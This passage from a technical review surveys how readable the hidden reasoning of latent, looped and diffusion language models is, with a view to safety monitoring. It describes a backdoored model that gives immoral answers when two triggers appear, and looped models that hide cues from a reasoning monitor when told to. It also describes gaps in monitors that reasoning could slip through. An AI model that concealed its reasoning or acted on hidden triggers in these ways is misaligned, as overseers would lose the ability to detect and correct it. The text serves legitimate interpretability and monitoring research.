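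The program then changed a number in the question, ran the model again and checked whether the same vector now showed the new result. If Izzy had 6 fewer medals instead of 5, 22 − 6 would give 16, but 6 + 22 − 10 would give 18. The step 22 − 5 passed all three tests, while 5 + 22 − 10 passed one. Some edits, such as changing Ali's medals, can't distinguish the two because they alter both results equally. The program confirmed 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390 in the same way, and linked the steps into a solution.

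This method found a complete solution for 93% of the GPT-2 Coconut model's correct answers when each step had to pass one of three tests, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. The rates for wrong answers were up to 62 percentage points lower, so failing to find a solution could be a warning that the answer is wrong. The method only works on problems whose numbers are all different and each fit in a single token, so it could be applied to only 460 of the 1,319 test problems.

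These edits change the question rather than changing the vectors directly. They show that what a vector decodes to changes with the calculation, which is much better evidence than a single match, but the model could still get its answer another way. Dilgren and Wiegreffe accept this and don't claim that the solutions they found caused the answers.

### The same patterns without the feedback

Two months later, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, asked whether the readable patterns depend on feeding vectors back. Their main control kept Coconut's format and staged training but replaced the thoughts with fixed "pause" tokens. These tokens are the same for every question, so nothing passes from the end of one step to the start of the next. The model can still do some computation at those positions because they attend to the question.

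Researchers measured how much probability a model solving ProsQA problems gave to the names one step from the starting point, then two steps, and so on. Coconut's probability for the correct names rose with each thought. Earlier studies had found the same rise and interpreted it as a sign of parallel search, but the pause model showed it too. In a Coconut model that sometimes practised examples from other stages of training, the probability fell, even though the model still fed its vectors back.

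On arithmetic, the pause model's vectors contained correct intermediate results more often than CODI's did. In CODI, vectors with results alternate with vectors without them. A similar pattern appeared in a GPT-2 model that had only learned to write out its steps, when the researchers forced it to produce continuous thoughts.

Aswal and colleagues then removed the thoughts altogether. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after.

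| Model | ProsQA, GPT-2 | Arithmetic, GPT-2 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 → 97.8 | 35.7 → 7.7 | 33.2 → 12.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 → 80.0 | 41.8 → 25.6 | 44.6 → 23.5 |
| Pause tokens, no feedback | 95.4 → 95.6 | 26.4 → 21.4 | 26.8 → 3.9 |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 96.0 → 91.8 | 30.8 → 39.1 | 51.7 → 49.4 |

Removing Coconut's thoughts cut its accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%, but this doesn't prove that it reasons in them. The Llama pause model had a similar drop, from 26.8% to 3.9%, when it lost its pause tokens, which carry no information about the problem. Removing those tokens removes the computation at six positions and leaves the model with an unfamiliar format, and either change could explain the drop. The GPT-2 model with mixed stages improved without its thoughts, perhaps because it went back to writing out the steps, which its training had also included.

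### What survives of the decoding claims

The controls count most strongly against the idea that Coconut searches many paths in parallel on ProsQA. The pattern that suggested parallel search also appears without feedback, and the model answers equally well without any thoughts.

They weaken the arithmetic results less. A pause model can also calculate 30 and 40 at its extra positions, so the readings from Coconut can be correct even if the same numbers appear in the pause model's vectors. But a readable 30 isn't evidence that the feedback produced it. Aswal and colleagues also counted single intermediate results, a less demanding test than Dilgren and Wiegreffe's search for complete solutions.

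Separate evidence indicates that the contents of the thoughts matter in arithmetic. In the average-thought test, the GPT-2 Coconut model lost 26 points even though the test kept all six positions. Aswal and colleagues ran a model on two questions with different answers and copied the activations at the thought positions from one run into the other. In the GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI, this moved the output towards the answer to the question the thoughts came from, more strongly than copying the activations at the question's positions did. In the Llama versions, copying the thought activations had the same effect for CODI but almost no effect for Coconut. For CODI, Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues, who found the results of the first two steps of three-step problems in the third and fifth thoughts and confirmed by intervention that the model's answers depended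 on them.

So in some small models, the thoughts hold intermediate results that help determine the answer. We do not know how the model gets from 10 and 3 to 30, or whether it could have reached 70 some other way. In Engels and colleagues' terms, this is partial variable transparency with very little algorithmic transparency.

### A decoder built in from the start

Vocabulary projection wasn't designed for continuous thoughts, and it can show only single tokens. In *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026) instead designed a model called FLaRe around a purpose-built decoder. They first trained one network to compress a written solution into eight vectors of 512 numbers each, and another to reconstruct the solution from them. The reasoning model then learned to produce such vectors from a question. It starts with random numbers in all eight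 vectors and refines them together, whereas Coconut feeds each thought into the next.

The decoder recovered every expected intermediate result, in order, for 49% of questions. The figures were 19% for Coconut and 39% for CODI, but those models have no decoder of their own, so the researchers read the top token of each vector instead.

A fluent decoder brings a new risk, because it can turn a slightly garbled vector into a tidy solution. FLaRe's decoder is a language model with 3 billion weights, three times as many as the main reasoning model in the study. Ouali and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and it shows in their results. The decoded solutions were right for 62.6% of questions, but the reasoning model's own answers from the same vectors were right for only 59.1%.

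They therefore tested whether the model's answers follow its thoughts. They changed one number in a question to make a twin with a different answer, then gave the model the original question with the thoughts it had produced for the twin. Models that wrote out their reasoning gave the twin's answer 97% of the time. CODI did so 32% of the time, Coconut 7%, and FLaRe 37% to 40%, depending on the stage of training. Some failures occurred because the twin's thoughts were already wrong. When FLaRe could solve both questions unaided, it followed the swapped thoughts 76% to 91% of the time.

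Coconut's 7% fits poorly with its collapse when the thoughts are removed, but it fits well with the copying experiment on Llama, the model family that Ouali and colleagues mostly used. Coconut models built on Llama do badly without their thoughts but seem to get little from the thoughts' content.

### Similar to written steps, but rarely used

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, studied larger models, with 3 to 8 billion weights. They compared the thoughts with the activations of an equivalent model at the end of each written step. A simple linear map could turn one set of vectors into a close match for the other, and they concluded that the thoughts are faithful, compressed versions of the steps. However, both sets come from the same question, so some of the similarity may reflect the question rather than the reasoning.

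Their own interventions weaken the conclusion further. Removing all the thoughts changed only 10.7% of answers. Transplanting the thoughts from another problem changed 2.5%, while transplanting written reasoning changed 95%. Small, targeted edits to an early thought changed up to 24.1% of answers, but one kind of edit followed the direction that most increased the probability of the correct answer. A researcher may be able to steer a model through a vector that the model doesn't normally rely on. On ProsQA, Aswal and colleagues likewise found that removing the thoughts had no effect, but that greatly amplifying the most sensitive directions in them could change the answer.

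### Detecting bad intentions

For safety, it may be enough to detect that a model is planning something harmful, without reading the plan. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, tested this on a GPT-2 Coconut model trained on stories about moral choices. The training examples paired immoral reasoning with a moral answer when the prompt contained an "arming" trigger, and with an immoral answer when it also contained a "release" trigger. In tests, the model gave moral answers 91.7% of the time with the arming trigger alone and immoral answers 87.6% of the time with both.

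Ramjee trained a probe on the thoughts to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the release trigger, then tested whether it could distinguish prompts with the arming trigger from prompts with none. Accuracy fell steadily from 89.4% on the first thought to 58.3% on the sixth, compared with 50% for guessing. Ramjee infers that the model plans the harm early and suppresses it later, and recommends that monitors focus on early thoughts.

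A simpler explanation for the result is that the probe detects leftover traces of the arming trigger, the only token that differs between the two groups of prompts in both training and testing. Such a probe would pass the test, and its accuracy would also fall as the traces faded. A harmless token in the same place would have been a useful control. A real model with bad intentions would not have a trigger in its prompt, so the 89.4% gives little idea of how well this kind of probe would work on one.

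### A recovered search algorithm

The most complete account of reasoning in continuous thoughts comes from a very small model. In *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) trained four-layer transformers from scratch on three- to six-step puzzles like those in ProsQA, then tested them on puzzles of seven to twelve steps. In one version, the model had to answer from its six thoughts alone, without access to the question.

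They made pairs of puzzles that differed only in two links at a chosen distance from the starting point, which changed the right answer, and copied one thought from one run into the other. Copying an early thought could switch the model's answer when the links were close to the starting point, but only a later thought could when they were further away. This is what one would expect if the model works outwards from the starting point. The pattern was weaker in a version closer to Coconut, which could still see the question, and absent in a pause-token control.

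Cheng and Zhang also located the parts responsible. When they kept only 8 of the 20 attention heads and perceptrons that run during the thoughts, the model made the same choice between two answers on 90.9% of new puzzles. Keeping random sets of eight preserved the choice on 55.8%. One attention head finds statements that begin with a name the model has already reached and retrieves the name at the end of each. A perceptron then helps add that name to the next thought, and the process repeats.

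This account passes the test that the claims about Coconut failed, because the control without feedback doesn't show the pattern. It also describes a procedure, whereas vocabulary projection gives only a series of values. Training probably explains the difference. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point to work by Michael Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, who found parallel search on ProsQA in models trained from scratch but not in models that had first learned ordinary language. Cheng and Zhang's model also couldn't answer without using its continuous thoughts, whereas an existing language model usually still can after a developer adds them.

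### Zeros and random vectors

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, built such a model from Qwen3-8B. It writes most of its reasoning, about 1,700 tokens per problem on a test of competition mathematics, and chooses when to switch into continuous thoughts. Its accuracy of 79.3% was close to the 80.6% of a model that reasoned only in writing. To see whether the thoughts mattered, they took problems that the model had solved with at least one stretch of thoughts, and interfered with the vector fed into each latent step:

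| What the model received | Problems still correct |
|---|---|
| The normal vector | 100% (by selection) |
| A random vector of the same length | 90.5% |
| No latent step at all | 81.0% |
| A vector of zeros | 33.3% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the thoughts carry out specific and important computation. The loss of 66.7 points from zeroing may not reflect the loss of a vector's content, because a vector of zeros is unlike anything the model received in training and could disrupt it whatever the original contained. The random vector is a better test because it keeps the original's length but, in a space of thousands of dimensions, points in an almost unrelated direction. That replacement lowered the score by only 9.5 points, so most of these answers did not depend on what the vector held.

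Even the 9.5 points may overstate its importance. The researchers chose only problems that the model had solved, so a disturbance could lower the score but not raise it. The losses also match 14, 2 and 4 problems out of 21, which suggests that the sample was about that size. If so, the gap between a random vector and no latent step is only two problems. The extra pass may still help, since the model can attend to its earlier text during that pass whatever vector it receives.

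Projecting the first latent step onto the vocabulary produced words that fit the problem, such as "angle" and "inverse" for a trigonometry problem. Without the intervention, a reader could easily have taken these words for the model's reasoning.

### From small models to large ones

Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are the largest models in any of these experiments. The searches for complete solutions used models with at most about a billion weights, and the recovered algorithm came from a four-layer network. Nearly all the models had about six thoughts to work with, on problems a schoolchild could do or puzzles with invented words.

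The results show no clear trend that would extend to larger models. Between GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, the share of Coconut's answers with a confirmed solution fell by up to 49 percentage points, while CODI's changed by no more than 8. The thoughts of the 8-billion-weight models made little difference to most answers, but those models differ from GPT-2 in training as well as size. Yang and colleagues' model could also rely on its written text. A large model's thoughts might affect its answers much more if it had to do long calculations in them.

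Vector reasoning might be much harder to read in other models than in Coconut and CODI. These two learn from written solutions, and their vector thoughts replace the written steps, which is probably why numbers like 30 and 40 are visible in those thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that vocabulary projection may fail on a model that learns to reason in vectors during pretraining, without written steps to imitate. Even with Coconut and CODI, the program found fewer than half of the five-step solutions in the GPT-2 versions. Nobody has tried anything similar on a chain of a thousand thoughts.

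## Do looped and diffusion models hide more of their reasoning?

A model like Coconut can produce many continuous thoughts before it writes a word. Looped models repeat some of their layers before each token, and diffusion models revise a whole block of text at once. Both also do much of their work in vectors, but they return to text more regularly than Coconut does. How much reasoning they hide depends on how much they work out between those returns and on whether anyone can read the vectors.

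### How Huginn loops

Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion weights, has eight blocks, each built like a layer of an ordinary transformer. Two entry blocks process the input, four middle blocks run repeatedly, and two exit blocks prepare the result for the output step. If *e* is the output of the entry blocks and *R* stands for the four repeated blocks, loop *i* computes

*s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁)

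where *s*₀ is a set of random numbers. Every loop therefore receives the processed input again, along with the result of the loop before. Huginn's developers varied the number of loops during training, so users can choose how many to run. With 16 loops, each token passes through 2 + (4 × 16) + 2 = 68 blocks, slightly more than the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B.

Ouro, a family of looped models from ByteDance, normally runs its whole stack of layers four times and receives the input only before the first pass. The version with 2.6 billion weights has 48 layers, so four passes give it an effective depth of 192.

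Looping increases opaque serial depth, the longest chain of dependent operations between readable states, roughly in proportion to the number of loops. This depth usually doesn't grow with the amount of text, since the model still produces a token at the end of each pass. The forum post *recurrent kv cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes an exception. A transformer stores vectors from earlier tokens in a cache that attention reads, and the looped model Huginn has a memory-saving option in which several loops share the same space. With ten loops and five spaces, the sixth loop overwrites what the first one stored, so the next token's first loop reads a vector from the previous token's sixth loop. A calculation can then continue from token to token without passing through the text, and opaque serial depth grows with the length of the output.

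### Two readings of the same vector

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for intermediate steps in Huginn's loops. They asked it questions such as (9 + 8) × 2, made it answer immediately, and read the vector after each block in two ways. One was vocabulary projection. The other, which they call the coda lens, first sends the vector through the two exit blocks, as Huginn itself does after its last loop. The two methods gave very different results for the same vectors:

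| Vector taken after | Vocabulary projection | Exit blocks, then projection |
|---|---|---|
| First repeated block | "5", "3", "1" | "answer", "answers", "clarification" |
| Fourth repeated block | "inc", "unity", "friendships" | "6", "5", "1" |

The two methods disagreed in every loop. With vocabulary projection, many of the top tokens were numbers after the first three repeated blocks, but almost none were after the fourth. With decoding through the exit blocks, almost none of the top tokens were numbers after the first two blocks, but nearly all were after the fourth.

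Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth block's output needs an unusual format because it goes to both the next loop and the exit blocks. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) finds a pattern consistent with this in many looped models, including Huginn. Each repeated block settles at its own fixed point, where its output hardly changes from one loop to the next. So the vectors after the fourth block resemble one another but not those after the first, and a method that fails on a block in one loop will keep failing on it in later loops. Someone who applied only vocabulary projection to the fourth block would see nonsense, even though the vector contained readable numbers.

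Lu and colleagues looked for steps in the blocks that each method reads best, using 67 questions that Huginn had answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were both single digits. For 2 × 3 + 1, a model that works in steps should show 6 before 7. Instead, both results rose quickly in the first few loops, with the final one generally ahead. In most examples, the two switched order around the sixth loop. This might mean that the model revises its answer based on the intermediate result, but nobody has tested this.

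Lu and colleagues don't rule out hidden steps that their methods missed. Huginn was also a weak test subject, since it answered only 19% of the full set of questions correctly. On school word problems, its accuracy without written reasoning rose from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32, and didn't improve after that. When it could write out its reasoning, it scored at least 24.9%. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) likewise found that Huginn's answer stops changing at a point unrelated to the problem's difficulty, and that more loops bring no benefit. On these tasks, Huginn may show few hidden steps because it does little reasoning in its loops.

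### A looped model that does reason in steps

Small models trained for the purpose give clearer results. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained looped models from scratch on invented facts and asked them questions that required combining those facts. A real-world example is "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?", which requires finding John Lennon first and then Yoko Ono.

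In a four-layer model with two loops, vocabulary projection showed the linking entity first and the answer later in the calculation. Early in training, the model answered practised questions correctly with no readable linking entity, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. Once it had learned to combine facts, it could also answer questions built from facts that training had never combined. Ordinary transformers with four and eight layers never managed this. Kohli and colleagues' explanation is that an ordinary transformer may store the second fact only in its early layers. The calculation would then have left those layers by the time it needed the fact, whereas a looped model goes through them again.

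More loops also allowed longer chains. A model trained with eight loops learned to combine up to 16 facts, and up to 24 when it ran extra loops in testing. Beyond a certain number of loops, its answers got worse. A looped model can therefore do a long calculation before it produces a token, but it has to learn to do so in training, and Huginn apparently didn't learn to do this for arithmetic.

A successful probe inside a loop isn't enough to show that reasoning takes place there. Fatima, in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, trained a looped model with 2.3 million weights on a task whose input sometimes leaked information about the reward. Probes on the model's vectors scored perfectly at every loop depth, but so did probes on the model before this training and probes on the input alone. Because the property could be read directly from the input, the perfect scores were not evidence of what the loops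 did with it.

### What later loops change

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) tracked the most likely token after every loop in eight models, including Huginn and four versions of Ouro. In six of them, the top choice after the first loop was already the final one for 76% to 89% of answer tokens. Later loops mostly made the leading token more probable. Huginn was slower, with 33% of its tokens settled after one loop and 90% only after 8 to 11 of its 16 loops.

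The top choice switched about as often on harder mathematics problems as on easier ones. However, these averages cover every token of the models' written answers, including many that any model could predict immediately. The difficult part of a problem might depend on a few tokens that need all the loops, and those tokens would barely affect the average.

Olszowiec and colleagues also compared what attention heads, the separate units within an attention module, do in each loop. In the last repeated layer, the only one they examined, heads kept much the same role throughout. They could have changed roles, for example by looking at the previous word in one loop and retrieving a distant fact in the next. If other layers behave the same way, a researcher who works out what a head does in one loop will largely know what it does in the others.

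### Unspoken steps in Ouro and Huginn

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) applied Gurnee and colleagues' method to Ouro and Huginn to examine tokens that require some thought. One prompt asked for the currency of the country shaped like a boot. In the middle layers of Ouro's first loop, the readings were words such as "boots" and "footwear". In the second loop they included "Italy", which appears nowhere in the prompt. For an easier question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" appeared by the end of the first loop, while the sum 47 + 38 didn't settle in the middle layers until the fourth loop. These are only a few prompts, but they show differences that an average over all tokens could hide.

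When a prompt asked Huginn for the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" was readable from the second or third loop to the last. Huginn receives the processed input, *e*, again in every loop, and it seems to need *e* to keep the answer readable, rather than working the answer out once and storing it. When Wang and Reid cut off *e* from the eighth loop onward, the answer's median rank in the readings fell from 11 to 2,749 within one loop and soon reached chance level.

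That result alone could have occurred because the input was unfamiliar, so they also replaced *e* with the input for a question that differed by one word. The output changed to the new question's answer in all 30 trials, including those that made the switch in the twelfth of 16 loops. Traces of the old answer faded within about two loops. Together, the experiments suggest that Huginn keeps recomputing its answer from the input. The readings had correctly identified "Tokyo" but didn't show how the model maintained that answer.

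Ouro receives its input only once, yet its later loops also rebuild earlier results. Wang and Reid swapped one concept for another during the calculation, much as Gurnee and colleagues swapped a spider for an ant. The answer changed to fit the new concept in 38% of trials when they made the swap in the second, third and fourth loops, but in only 21% when they made it in the second alone. When the swap in the second loop alone failed, the new answer rose at first, then fell as the original recovered.

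Deleting a single concept's direction in Ouro's second loop changed none of 42 correct answers. Deleting ten directions instead of one left only 6 of the 42 unchanged, while deleting ten unrelated directions had little effect. This suggests that Ouro does use the vectors there. An intervention in one loop can therefore fail to change the answer because a later loop corrects for it, and researchers may have to intervene in several loops before they can say that a state doesn't matter.

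In Huginn, a lens fitted to one point in the calculation gives useful readings only for the two or so loops before it, even when another lens can read the answer in other loops. The repetition does save researchers from fitting a lens for every loop, because a lens fitted to one loop is almost identical to the corresponding lens for another.

The Jacobian lens has a more serious limit, which also applies to ordinary transformers. It measures how a state affects what comes next, so it can't detect information that a model holds but isn't using at that moment. If a monitor used the lens and found nothing, that would be only weak evidence that the model isn't holding a plan to act on later.

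### Does looping make written reasoning less informative?

Looped models can still write out their reasoning, but extra loops might make it less necessary for them to do so. This was the main worry about GPT-6 Astra's reported architecture. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested this possibility on two Ouro models trained to reason in writing, running each with 4, 6 and 8 loops without changing its weights.

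As in the hint experiments, a monitor judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged a cue and relied on it. The researchers tested eight groups of questions, with and without an instruction to leave the cue out of the reasoning. Extra loops consistently lowered the monitor's scores only when the model was told to leave out the cue, and only for the logic, science and engineering groups. The table gives results for the smaller Ouro model under one version of the instruction.

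| Questions | Monitorability, 4 → 8 loops | Correct answers, 4 → 8 loops | Average tokens written, 4 → 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% → 41.8% | 54.0% → 49.0% | 10,276 → 10,592 |
| Science | 40.8% → 23.6% | 52.4% → 59.3% | 7,082 → 7,432 |
| Engineering | 54.4% → 43.6% | 64.2% → 56.7% | 7,693 → 8,033 |

The model wrote slightly more with eight loops, so shorter reasoning can't explain the drop, although it explained much of the decline in Astra. Across all tasks, Wang and colleagues found no significant link between changes in monitorability and changes in length or accuracy. In the examples they examined, the model with more loops tended to either treat the cue as a check on its own work or not mention it.

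These figures don't show that the extra loops allowed more unwritten reasoning. If they had, accuracy might have risen along with concealment, but it fell on two of the three groups. The model may simply have become better at following the instruction, which would be a change in controllability. Ouro was also trained with four loops, so the extra loops took it outside its training conditions. Olszowiec and colleagues found that the reasoning versions of Ouro predict prompt text best after one or two loops on most datasets and get worse with each further loop. A model built for eight loops might behave differently.

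Wang and colleagues then compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, a model that runs its 22 layers twice, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. Without any instruction to conceal the cue, its average score was 81.4%, while the ordinary models scored between 67.2% and 76.9%. With the instruction used in the table, it scored 78.8% and the others scored between 66.2% and 79.3%. So the looped model was no harder to monitor than its counterparts. But the models differ in their training data and much else, and two loops is a mild form of looping. Looping by itself evidently doesn't make written reasoning uninformative, but these experiments don't show whether that holds for a much larger model with many more loops.

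### How DiffusionGemma writes

A looped model still writes its text in order, one token at a time. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in June 2026, works on 256 tokens at once. It has the same basic layers as Gemma 4 26B, an ordinary model, but uses them to revise a block of text called the canvas:

1. The canvas starts as a row of random tokens.
2. In each denoising step, the model processes the whole canvas and gives every position a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Attention runs in both directions, so a position can draw on text that comes after it.
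3. The software picks a token for every position, keeps those where the model is most certain and puts random tokens in the other places.
4. The next step receives this canvas, along with a vector for each position.

The vector is a weighted mixture of token vectors. If *p*(*v*) is the probability of token *v* after an adjustment that favours likely tokens, and *E*[*v*] is the token's own vector, then the vector passed on is

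*s* = the sum of *p*(*v*) × *E*[*v*] over all tokens *v*

If the model gives "8" a probability of 0.7 and "9" a probability of 0.3 at some position, the vector for that position is 0.7 × *E*[8] + 0.3 × *E*[9]. The vector therefore includes a contribution from "9" even if the canvas shows only "8".

No token is final until the last step, because the model predicts every position again at each step. The software allows up to 48 steps but usually stops after 12 to 16, when the predictions have high confidence and are no longer changing. The finished text then becomes part of the prompt, and the model starts a new canvas if it has more to write.

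### Are the vectors between steps readable?

If nobody can read the vectors, the longest hidden calculation runs through all 48 steps, and Engels and colleagues put the upper bound on opaque serial depth at 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model. The bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma's, if the vectors are readable, because that calculation is then a single step long. With the usual 12 to 16 steps, the bound with unreadable vectors would be roughly 7 to 10 times Gemma's.

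To find out which figure applies, the researchers restricted what the vectors could carry. In one version, they kept the probabilities of the eight most likely tokens at each position and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. In another, they kept only tokens with a probability of at least 0.03, so there could never be more than 33. They then rebuilt each vector from the altered probabilities and let the model continue. The model performed as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science, so its performance on these tests didn't depend on anything else the vectors contained.

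The restricted vectors contain more than a list of words because they keep the exact probabilities of the remaining tokens. A model could in principle encode information in small differences between probabilities, such as 0.61 versus 0.62. The test doesn't rule this out, though nothing suggests that DiffusionGemma does it.

Engels and colleagues next looked at what the remaining tokens were, using the model's responses to 800 requests from real users. Most were guesses at the final text. They matched the token that ended up at the same position or within ten places of it, or were similar in meaning to one of those. Among tokens with a probability above 0.03, more than 85% fell into these categories even in the first steps. The eight most likely tokens included many more that fitted none of the categories, particularly late in the process, when the model was often almost certain of one token.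 The other seven were probably noise, but the researchers couldn't rule out that some carried hidden reasoning.

The categories are broad. A token counts as a guess if it matches any of 21 nearby tokens or is among the 50 closest in meaning to one of them, so about a thousand tokens could qualify. Even so, the two results together are good evidence that the vectors are mostly readable, although they would still count as unreadable under Sheffield and colleagues' fixed rules.

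In Guan and colleagues' tests, DiffusionGemma's written reasoning was also about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4's, even though DiffusionGemma wrote less. Only six of the twelve public datasets allowed a comparison. The answers ran over many canvases, and the model passes ordinary text from one canvas to the next. It is still unknown how well a monitor would do when all the reasoning fits inside a single canvas.

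### Why the procedure is harder to follow

An ordinary transformer can't change a token once it has written it, so the order of the text is also the order of the steps. DiffusionGemma can write an answer first and work it out afterwards. When Engels and colleagues asked it to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, the model predicted at its first step that the text would end by about position 55, before it had settled on what to write. The final response was 50 tokens long. In code, the model often wrote the central loop before the variables that appear above it.

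The clearest example of a revised guess came from a question about how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800. The prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning. In the third step, the canvas was split between two versions, one with a two-digit answer, most likely 12, and one with a single digit. By the fourth step, 9 was the most likely answer. Over the next three steps, the model filled in its reasoning about square roots and changed the answer at the start to 8.

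Anyone can read those guesses, but they don't fully explain the change. Eight squares, those of 21 to 28, lie strictly between the limits. Including the endpoint 400, which is the square of 20, makes the count 9. The model might have corrected a miscalculation or stopped counting 400, and the sequence 12, 9, 8 would look the same either way. This is close to a real case of the diffusion model that Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagined.

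Sometimes a necessary step disappears from the text. In another test, the model had to continue a series in which each number depends on earlier ones, and write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It often wrote the 3 first, filled in the later numbers, and then replaced the 3 with "Gold". The final text therefore omits a digit that the model apparently used to continue the series. The order in which the tokens appeared suggests that the model used the digit, and changing the 3 to another digit partway through would test this directly.

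The model can also keep several possibilities open at once. It may spread a word such as "bracket" over many neighbouring positions before its position is fixed. In the question about squares, the two versions of the response differed mainly in spacing, because a second digit would push all the later words along by one. Engels and colleagues found no convincing case of the model holding two responses with quite different meanings, but they think it might happen. A monitor with the likely tokens at each position could have trouble telling which ones belonged together.

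The record of steps can show when a model settled on its answer. If the model did so in the first step and spent the next ten composing an argument for it, the argument probably didn't produce the answer. An ordinary transformer's text can't show this, because the argument comes out in the same order whether or not the model had already settled on its answer. To use this evidence, a monitor would need the likely tokens from every step, so its input would be much longer and take more compute to process.

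Engels and colleagues warn that their reassuring results may not apply to other models. DiffusionGemma builds the vectors it passes on from the vectors of ordinary tokens, which keeps them close to words, but a different design might not. Even with the same design, extensive reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result could make the vectors less readable. Future diffusion models may also have much larger canvases. A model that could fit several thousand tokens on one canvas might finish a long argument there, revising it in any order, before any of it became fixed text.

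## How much can be recovered from an ordinary transformer with full access?

An ordinary transformer has no loops to unroll or drafts to compare, but researchers who have its weights still lack a useful list of its parts. Individual neurons are poor candidates because many respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them.

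### Splitting activations into features

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to undo this mixing. A sparse autoencoder is a small network, trained separately from the model, that rewrites an activation as a sum of features. Each feature is a direction in vector space that researchers hope stands for one concept. The autoencoder has many more features than the activation has numbers, but it uses only a few features for each activation.

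If *h* is the activation, the autoencoder first works out the strength of every feature,

*z* = σ(*W*in *h* + *b*)

where σ changes negative values to zero. It then rebuilds the activation from the features:

*ĥ* = *W*out *z*

Each column of *W*out is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average, over a large number of activations:

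‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ (|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, weighted by λ. Suppose λ is 0.1. A description with a hundred active features might have an error of 1 and a total strength of 80, for a score of 1 + 8 = 9. A description with ten features might have an error of 5 and a total strength of 20, for a score of 5 + 2 = 7. Training would favor the second because its score is lower, although it is less accurate. The method is designed to give up some accuracy so that the list of features is short enough for people to read.

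The autoencoder could lower the penalty without changing the result by halving every strength and doubling the length of every column, so developers usually fix the length of the columns. The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. One alternative drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* strongest features for each activation, with *k* commonly between 32 and 150. According to the survey by Barez and colleagues, no version is best for every purpose, and in a poorly tuned autoencoder between 10% and 50% of the features almost never become active.

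An autoencoder's training objective does not include meaning, so researchers label a feature by reading passages in which it is strongly active and looking for what they have in common. A feature with a clear label may still matter little to the model's answer. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained an autoencoder on GPT-2 Small as it completed sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The full set of features explained 99.7% of the variation in the activations, while the fifteen that responded strongly to particular names explained only 31%. Those fifteen were the obvious candidates for the features the model used, but when Munigety removed them all, the model still preferred the right name in 98% of prompts.

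Removing such features weakened the model's preference, so they contributed to the answer but weren't necessary for it. The most selective features also tended to have the least effect. This result comes from one task on a small 2019 model, but it shows why well-labelled features need to be tested by intervention, just as successful probes do.

### From features to a graph

A list of features describes a model's state, but not how the model gets from one state to the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a way to trace those steps. Its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

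The method uses a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the vector it receives. A transcoder receives the vector that enters a layer and predicts what the layer's perceptron will produce from it, so its features can stand in for part of the calculation. In the cross-layer version, a feature can also contribute to the perceptron outputs of every later layer:

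predicted output of layer *n* = the sum of *W*(*k*→*n*) × *a*(*k*) over all layers *k* up to *n*

Here *a*(*k*) contains the strengths of the features that read from layer *k*. Training again balances accuracy against a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

Replacing the perceptrons with the transcoder gives a model that only approximates the original. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add a correction wherever the two differ. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on every other, at their original values. The corrected model produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and the input to each feature is now a simple sum.

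An attribution graph is a diagram of those sums. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the likely outputs and the corrections, which appear as error nodes. An edge represents the direct effect of one node on another:

effect of *s* on *t* = strength of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

If a "Texas" feature has a strength of 2 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5, the edge between them has a value of 1. The sum of all the edges into "say Austin" determines how active that feature is.

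Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Software removes the least influential parts, which cuts the number of nodes to about a tenth and reduces the share of the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. The researchers then group similar features by hand. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they treat it as a hypothesis about the original model. They test it by suppressing features in the original and checking whether the predicted changes follow.

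### How Claude adds 36 and 59

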